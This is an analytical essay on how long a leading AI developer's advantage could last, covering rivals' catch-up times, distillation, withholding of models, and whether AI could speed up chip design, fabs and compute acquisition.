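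Historical examples also suggest that rivals can erode a lead. In the article on the RAND model, Sytsma points out that Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded as others learned to make the same things. But this took years in both cases, and an AI leader could use even one year to sign contracts for most of the chips that factories will make in the next three years.

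## How quickly do rivals catch up by copying?

Since late 2024, another American developer has usually matched the strongest public model within three to seven months, and a Chinese developer within four to nine. Copying explains part of that speed. Rivals rebuild methods that a release has shown to work, hire people who know those methods, and train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models. Most of this copying depends on the leader selling its best models, so a leader that could afford to keep them private would be much harder to copy.

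### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI publishes release dates and scores for the models on its capabilities index. If successive leading models from the same company count as one lead, first place changed hands nine times between March 2023 and September 1, 2026:

| Developer | Took the lead with | Date | Weeks in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 |
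| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 31 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 26 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | At least 12 |

OpenAI held first place for about 80% of that time, but individual models stayed there for much less time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days, no later model has stayed there for 100 days, and the median is about seven weeks.

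The index exaggerates how often the lead changes, because it counts any increase, however small. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. The latest change is just as doubtful, since an earlier version of the index put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. By mid-November the two companies were level again, and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives their newest models roughly the same score.

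A company can also hold first place for months with a rival one point behind. The calendar lag is a better measure of how fast others follow. This table counts the months from the release of a leading model, all six of them from OpenAI, until a rival released one with at least the same score:

| Leading model | Released | First American rival to match it | First Chinese developer to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
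| o1-mini | September 2024 | 5 months (Anthropic) | 4 months (DeepSeek) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3 months (Google) | 7 months (Alibaba) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7 months (Google) | 9 months (Moonshot) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 months (Google) | 8 months (Zhipu) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 4 months (Anthropic) | 7 months (Moonshot) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 3 months (Anthropic) | Not by September 1, 2026 |

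The seven-month lag for o3 is misleading, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three months. The lags also reflect everything rivals did to catch up, including their own research and new chips, so they don't measure the effect of copying alone.

The lags between American companies show no clear trend. METR found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after October 2025, but Anthropic did not pull away from OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of Fable 5 on the index a month after Fable 5's release. If AI is speeding up research, it seems to be doing so at both companies. The index covers only released models, however, so either company could have a larger lead in unreleased models.

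An event in October 2026 gives some evidence about private models. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. On that timeline, Anthropic did not copy the published result.

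This one case is weak evidence that the two companies' internal models were about equally good. People notice a coincidence like this and hear less about the problems that only one company solved. Two companies can also solve the same famous problem in the same month when one is well ahead on most other work. Also, a computer can check a proof, but much of AI research has no such test.

### Chinese and open-weight models

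Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. An October 2025 estimate of this lag was three months.

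The gap looks larger when Epoch AI gives it in points. The best open-weight models were 8 points behind, and the top of the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

Estimates disagreed most about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 wins over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5. Those models had come out one week and five weeks earlier, respectively. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was five points below Fable 5, roughly where OpenAI had been four months before. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*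 puts it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Mowshowitz adds that the lag is shorter in months than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning each contains more progress.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. That would make sense if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of American models, because those models refuse many requests for help with attacks, and a model cannot learn much about attacks from refusals.

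Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, which would make the lag look too short. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that earlier in 2026 the American institute tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own report had made the model look better. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record, but that is a difference in scores. A few points can represent many months if most models are near the top of a benchmark.

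The lag could also grow again. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that Chinese developers could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of chip export controls and partly because American companies are cracking down on distillation.

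### Rebuilding a method that works

Once a company shows that something is possible, others can pursue it with less fear of wasting their effort. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's full o1 took ten times as many. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

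Rebuilding takes months because a rival that knows a method exists still has to get it to work. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and they wouldn't need so many experiments if they could just adopt other people's findings.

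Researchers who change jobs can also tell their new employer which ideas worked and which failed, which can save it many experiments. But people move in both directions, and the richest companies pay best. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably does more to keep the American leaders close to one another than to help Chinese developers catch up.

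The leader can also copy its followers. DeepSeek published several methods for saving compute, and its richer rivals could use them. If the methods help both sides equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer has it answer a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Unlike rebuilding, this helps the follower much more than the leader. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

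Copying a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

It is harder to say how much compute this saves. On a test of graduate-level science, Qwen models from Alibaba that were distilled from R1 matched models with several times as much pretraining. On a mathematics test, they matched models with at least a hundred times as much. Because the saving varies so much between the two tests, it is a poor guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the tokens, but other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled and probably several times smaller than the originals, do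 nearly as well in some comparisons. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. On tests that need a lot of factual knowledge, the small models often do much worse.

Smaller copies also perform worse. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 80% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, one with 7 billion scored 56%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Distillation can't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason in many settings, so the follower has to do much of that training itself.

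Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, which is too little to close a tenfold gap. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At the recent pace, a tenfold gap equals about a year of progress. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to five, a twofold to threefold gap remains, or about four to six months. That is close to the lag of the best Chinese models in 2026. The match could be a coincidence, since the inputs are rough and the companies with the best Chinese models may have more compute than MiniMax and Zhipu.

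The leading American developers' compute differs by less than about a factor of two, so if copying cut the compute needed several-fold, it would more than make up the difference. But an American company that trained on a rival's outputs would be easier to sue than a Chinese one.

### The fast follower

A rival can also use the leader's model as a researcher. Parker Whitfill uses this possibility to argue that automated research doesn't guarantee a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival then buys access to GPT-8 and has it train a GPT-9. The rival is now ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

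At today's level of automation, it would be cheap for a rival to use a leading company's AI agents in its own research. If 1,000 researchers each used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, the rival would pay around $150 million a year in total, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute. The leading company would find this hard to stop, because work on AI models looks a lot like other programming. It can forbid customers to use its models to develop competing ones, but it is not obvious how it would notice every case.

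The argument has two weak points. Even with GPT-8, the rival needs its own chips for experiments and the final training run. OpenAI would also have used GPT-8 internally before selling it. If it did so for three months while its research ran at four times the old pace, it would have made a year's worth of normal progress by the time the rival could start.

A rival that wanted to rent as many automated researchers as the leader runs would need about as much compute as the leader uses for its own, and the leader would have no reason to sell it. Whitfill's follower is therefore in the best position while AI does a modest share of research, and in the worst position after full automation, when the lead would matter most.

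A leader can further protect itself by keeping its best model for internal use and selling a weaker one, or by selling finished products and narrow tools instead of access to a general model. It can also limit how much each customer uses and hide part of the output. OpenAI, for example, does not show the full reasoning of its reasoning models, partly so that competitors cannot train on it.

None of these measures helps against theft. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would have the full-quality model without distilling anything, and could train it further. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies of it, and might not get the code and data used to build it.

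### What withholding costs

A developer that keeps its best model private gives up the sales it would have made while that model was ahead. American rivals usually match a leading model after three to five months. If a leader held every model back for four months, its products would be about as good as its rivals' newest, and it would have to compete on price. Cheap open-weight models make that competition harder. Axios reports that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and ranked above it in one comparison of text answers.

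At September's revenue, losing a fifth of its sales would cost Anthropic roughly $1.1 billion a month. Given its compute commitments, it could not afford that for long without outside money.

Anthropic withheld some abilities in 2026. In June it launched two versions of a new model. According to the newsletter *Data Points*, Claude Mythos 5 could break into software that people had believed to be secure, and Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, limited what users could do in an unprecedented way. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes how the US government also restricted access to leading models that month. Kahn (2026) reported on July 2 that both Anthropic models were available again. Anthropic kept the two versions in its next release, with Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 alongside it, according to *Claude Fable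 and Mythos trim the verbiage*.

This is weak evidence that developers will withhold models to protect a lead. Mythos 5's ability to break into software suggests that Anthropic was mainly worried about misuse. Fable 5 also went straight to the top of Epoch's index, so rivals could still buy, study and imitate most of what the model could do. The developers were also using newer models internally, but a company needs some months to test a model before selling it anyway.

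If automated research opened a large gap, the leader would lose less by withholding its best model. In an ordinary race the leader is a few months ahead, and if it holds back its best model, the one it sells is no better than its rivals'. A leader that was three years of progress ahead could sell a model one year ahead of its rivals' and keep its best model private. Customers would still buy from it, and rivals that distilled the public model would end up two years behind the private one.

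### When the advantage is the number of researchers

The past cases of fast copying involved something that outsiders could see or use. Reasoning models relied on one main idea, and anyone who used o1 could tell that it worked. A leader with a million automated researchers would more likely gain from thousands of small improvements to data, training and code, most of which can't be detected in a finished product. A rival could notice that the leader's models had become better or cheaper, but would learn little about how.

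Hiring the leader's employees would probably also help rivals less. If AI systems chose and ran most experiments, fewer people would know the details, and what they knew would go out of date sooner. A former employee could still tell a rival which lines of research had worked. That might help a good deal if the rival were short of compute for experiments.

Rivals could keep distilling whatever models the leader released, and their own models could gain some skill at AI research this way. But a rival would have to run its copies on its own chips. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers of the same quality. A rival with as many chips as the leader could run as many researchers, and distillation might let it automate its research a few months sooner.

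The leader's internal model would be the most useful thing for a rival to copy, because it would give the rival the automated researchers themselves, but a stolen copy would quickly lose value. If the leader were moving at ten times the old pace, after about five weeks the copy would be behind by what used to be a year of progress, unless the thief had the compute to improve it just as fast. This is roughly what happens to DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

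Faster research by the leader makes every kind of copying less effective. Suppose a rival learns exactly how the leader's new model works and needs three months to train its own. If the leader's research has become ten times faster, it will make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in two and a half years. More efficient software would shorten the rival's training run, but the rival would have to copy that software first.

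Once the leader reaches its compute limit, its best methods stop improving, and rivals have time to reproduce them, hire people who know them, or distill the models the leader sells.

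## Could the leader's own AI shorten the wait for hardware?

AI already speeds up parts of chip design, and it could help factories and builders too. But making chips takes months and building fabs takes years, however good the plans are. Even if AI cut chip design time to a quarter of what it is now, getting from the first idea to the first installed chips would still take about half as long as it does today. Rivals would also get many of the improvements, because most chip suppliers sell to everyone.

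### Three loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three ways in which better AI could produce still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials.

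| Loop | What one turn requires | Time for one turn | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making new chips | Many months | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building new fabs | Years | 80% | 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

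Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and at 90% if the chip production loop runs too. These are rough guesses that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The odds are better for the two hardware loops, which are slower, than for software. Past data suggest that doubling all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, though AI would supply only the thinking and not the laboratories. In chip production, twice as many robots could build about twice as many factories and robots.

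How long a loop takes matters more for a lead than how likely it is to work. In two years, the software loop could run about eight times and the chip-technology loop perhaps once, while the first new fab might still be under construction.

In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and hardware only gradually takes over as the main source of progress. At the recent rate of tenfold growth a year, a thousandfold gain equals three years of progress, which is the smaller of the two ceilings in the two-lab model. Rivals would have time to catch up before the hardware loops sped up. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the hardware delays before software progress slows.

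### Chip design

The best evidence on AI in chip design comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It said its own models had sped up parts of the work. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes even that as fast for a leading AI chip.

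The nine-month figure leaves out some of the early work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the start of hiring for the team to tape-out. OpenAI's own timeline, which ServeTheHome reproduced from a conference in August, runs about a year, from a concept in late 2024 to tape-out in late 2025.

AI probably accounts for only a small part of the time saved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the models' effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us," according to All About Circuits. But *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that on OpenAI's podcast he spoke of saving weeks. He said the models had made parts of the chip much smaller, but he doubted that they had found anything human designers couldn't have. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, says it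 is unclear how extensively OpenAI used AI in the design. Broadcom's long experience in turning designs into working chips may have saved more time than AI did.

Other projects suggest that AI could do more. According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), an AI agent took 80 hours to design a chip for running language models, starting from a research paper on TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data such models work with. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's own AI chips. But *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that passing a limited set of tests doesn't prove that a design does everything it should, and that researchers have rarely tested these methods on AI chips. After a serious mistake, the designer has to wait for another batch of chips and pay for new masks, which print the chip's layers. The masks for a single 2-nanometer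 chip cost more than $30 million.

### A design four times as fast

Suppose AI cuts a chip's design time from 24 months to six, and the steps after tape-out take as long as before. The Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in late 2025 and ran OpenAI's coding model in the laboratory in early 2026, and OpenAI plans to put it into data centers by the end of 2026. On that schedule, about a year passes between tape-out and deployment. The table divides that year according to the usual times for making, packaging and installing chips.

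| Step | Ordinary design | Design in a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out | 24 months | 6 months |
| First batch made, packaged and tested | 5 months | 5 months |
| Production batch made, packaged and installed | 7 months | 7 months |
| Total | 36 months | 18 months |

Even if the design took no time, half of the process would remain, and the first chips would arrive a year later. A company could save a few months by starting production before it had finished testing the first batch, but it would risk having to throw the chips away.

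The example also assumes that the foundry has room. The wait for 3-nanometer production is more than twelve months, so the developer would have to book its wafers at about the time it started the design. If it booked them only after the first batch had passed its tests, the total would rise to at least 30 months.

Installing chips in large numbers takes much longer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Broadcom expected to complete their hardware rollout by the end of 2029, about four years after Jalapeño's tape-out. Designing the chip four times as fast would shorten the path to that date by a quarter, from 72 months to 54. The rollout includes later generations of the chip, so these figures overstate the wait for any single design.

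In the two-lab model, with research at ten times the old pace, the rival caught up after 10 to 18 months. A leader that began a new chip on the day it automated its research would install the first ones at month 18, too late to extend that lead. A chip already in design could arrive sooner. If it had a year of design left, AI could cut that to three months, and the first chips would arrive at month 15 instead of month 24. That might help if the rival took the full 18 months to catch up, but the leader would have only a small number of the new chips by then.

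### Factories, permits and construction

AI could raise a fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, by helping engineers trace defects to the machine or step that caused them. But if 80% of the chips on a wafer already work, a perfect yield would add only a quarter to output, once. If the world's compute doubled every ten months, it would grow that much in about three months anyway. Designers also rescue many faulty chips by switching off the broken parts, which leaves less to gain.

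Engineers can test some changes on partly finished wafers, but they learn how a change affects finished chips only after the wafers have finished the full process, which takes three to four months. AI could choose better changes to try, but that wouldn't move wafers through the factory faster. Nvidia said in 2024 that TSMC was beginning to use Nvidia's software for calculating mask patterns, to which Nvidia had added generative AI. Nvidia had earlier said the software could cut a calculation from two weeks to eight hours. Faster calculations help a new chip reach the factory sooner, but each wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps.

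Toolmakers could use AI to design machines that print more wafers an hour or break down less often. They would then have to build the new parts and install them in fabs, and they were already short of components in 2026. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect chip designs to improve sooner than ASML's machines, because existing fabs can often print a new design without delay.

AI can draft permit applications, check plans against building rules and schedule construction. In July 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a project in which AI would write the engineering and safety reports that nuclear plants need for their permits. Officials still have to review the documents, and the law requires some of the waiting. American rules can require a developer to measure air quality for up to a year before it applies to build a large source of pollution, and the public then gets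 at least 30 days to comment.

xAI's 97-day substation shows how much time planning and determination can save. If AI helped ordinary builders work like xAI, a large site might take about 16 months instead of 29. The site would still need turbines and transformers, which have long waiting lists.

**Robots.** Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate chip production last, because the work is so varied and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI. Companies have started with assembly. In 2025, Foxconn, which makes servers for Nvidia, said it would use humanoid robots at a new plant in Houston. But server assembly takes only a few weeks of the five to seven months needed to make an AI system, so even instant assembly would save little time.

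Robots could save more time in construction, where they could work through the night. Some steps would still take as long as before. For example, builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days. Faster building also helps only when the building is holding up the project. At Meta's Hyperion campus, the first buildings were complete more than two years before the power plants were due, so finishing them faster would not have let Meta use them sooner.

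### Can money buy the hardware sooner?

A leader could also use AI to get hardware indirectly, by selling better models and spending the revenue on more compute. OpenAI calls this cycle a flywheel. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, adds that the company also learns how to improve its products as it gains users (*The full stack behind abundant intelligence*). The cycle has worked for Anthropic, whose revenue and compute spending both grew quickly in 2026.

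For a single company, Cunningham and colleagues assume that it can buy more chips without changing their price much. That is reasonable for a small buyer in a market with spare capacity. In a shortage, a large buyer pushes up the price. Suppose suppliers can make 1 million chips this year, whatever anyone pays, and buyers spend $40 billion on them, or $40,000 a chip. The leader spends $4 billion and gets 100,000. Then better models let it triple its budget to $12 billion while its rivals spend as much as before:

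| | Before | Leader triples its budget | Everyone triples their budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $40 billion | $48 billion | $120 billion |
| Price per chip | $40,000 | $48,000 | $120,000 |
| Leader's chips | 100,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| Rivals' chips | 900,000 | 750,000 | 900,000 |

The leader gains 150,000 chips, and its rivals lose the same number. If the rivals' revenue also grows, which is likely if they follow a few months behind, the extra money goes to the chipmakers. In practice, suppliers hold prices down and ration chips, so the leader would probably gain fewer than 150,000, and the price would rise less.

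High chip prices eventually lead to more output because they give suppliers the money and the motive to expand. But expansion usually takes more than a year, even in an existing fab, so for the first year or two, extra spending on chips mainly moves them from one developer to another.

This also weakens the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' mathematical model, which assumes that when output rises by 1%, additions to the compute stock also rise by 1%. If the supply of chips is fixed, worldwide additions don't rise at all, and only the software loop is left. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

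### When software and hardware research speed each other up

Software and hardware research could together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone, because better chips give software researchers more compute and better software gives chip designers more capable AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth accelerates if the feedback between fields and the feedback from higher output funding more research together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

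Two fields are enough to show how this works. When software gets 1% better, it has to gain 1% more each month just to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Say that a 1% improvement in software raises its monthly gain by p percent, and a 1% improvement in hardware raises the monthly gain in hardware by q percent. If p and q are both below 1, growth in each field slows down when the other stands still. Now let x be the percentage by which 1% better hardware raises the monthly gain in software, and y the percentage by which 1% better software raises the monthly gain in hardware. The two fields accelerate together if:

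x × y > (1 − p) × (1 − q)

For example, if p and q are both 0.7, the right side is 0.09. With x and y at 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and growth accelerates. With x and y at 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and growth slows. The general condition covers any number of fields and includes the money loop.

In one of their simulations, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result means only that growth would keep speeding up until it reached some limit not included in the equations. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

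The result makes long-run acceleration more plausible, but it has little bearing on a lead of a year or two. The condition determines whether growth speeds up, but it doesn't account for the time needed to make a chip or build a fab. Within six years, rivals could install several generations of chips, including some that the leader's AI had helped improve.

### Who keeps the gain?

A software improvement can stay inside the company that made it, but most hardware improvements pass through suppliers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) notes that Cadence and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, offer AI agents for chip design. Any chip designer can buy them. If TSMC used AI to raise its yields, all its customers could get more chips. ASML also sells its machines to TSMC's competitors, so better machines could help them too.

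A developer that designs its own chips can keep more of the gain. OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan and colleagues could test on several open models. It uses 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, and OpenAI says it does substantially more work per watt than the best current chips. It would therefore help a developer that is short of electricity as well as one short of chips. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that OpenAI has not ruled out selling the chip more widely but expects to need the supply itself for a long time.

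Even so, OpenAI depends on suppliers that its rivals also use. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer lines, where other AI chips are also waiting for capacity. Each chip needs 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and Broadcom, which supplies the network switches, also helps Google make its chips. A better design increases the computing OpenAI gets from each wafer, but not the number of wafers it can get. Tom's Hardware doubts that the chip's fastest number format is precise enough for training, so the chip may help mainly with inference, including running automated researchers.

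Google designs its own AI chips but sells Anthropic access to them. If AlphaEvolve's simpler circuit is in the chips that Anthropic uses, Google's AI has helped a direct competitor.

A leader could also trade its AI's help for a larger share of a supplier's output. Suppose it buys 15% of a foundry's AI chips, and its unreleased AI raises the foundry's output by 10%. If the foundry divides the extra chips among its customers in the usual proportions, they all get 10% more and the leader gains no advantage over its rivals. If the leader gets all the extra chips, its supply rises by two-thirds. TSMC says it does not favor particular customers, so it might refuse, but a foundry that needed the help badly enough could accept.

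If progress came to depend on building factories, the advantage could also move between countries. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think software-only acceleration would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are. Improving chip technology would also require the participation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Rapid factory building might favor China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly and have fewer regulatory obstacles. China's construction speed would help it less until it made or bought advanced chipmaking tools.
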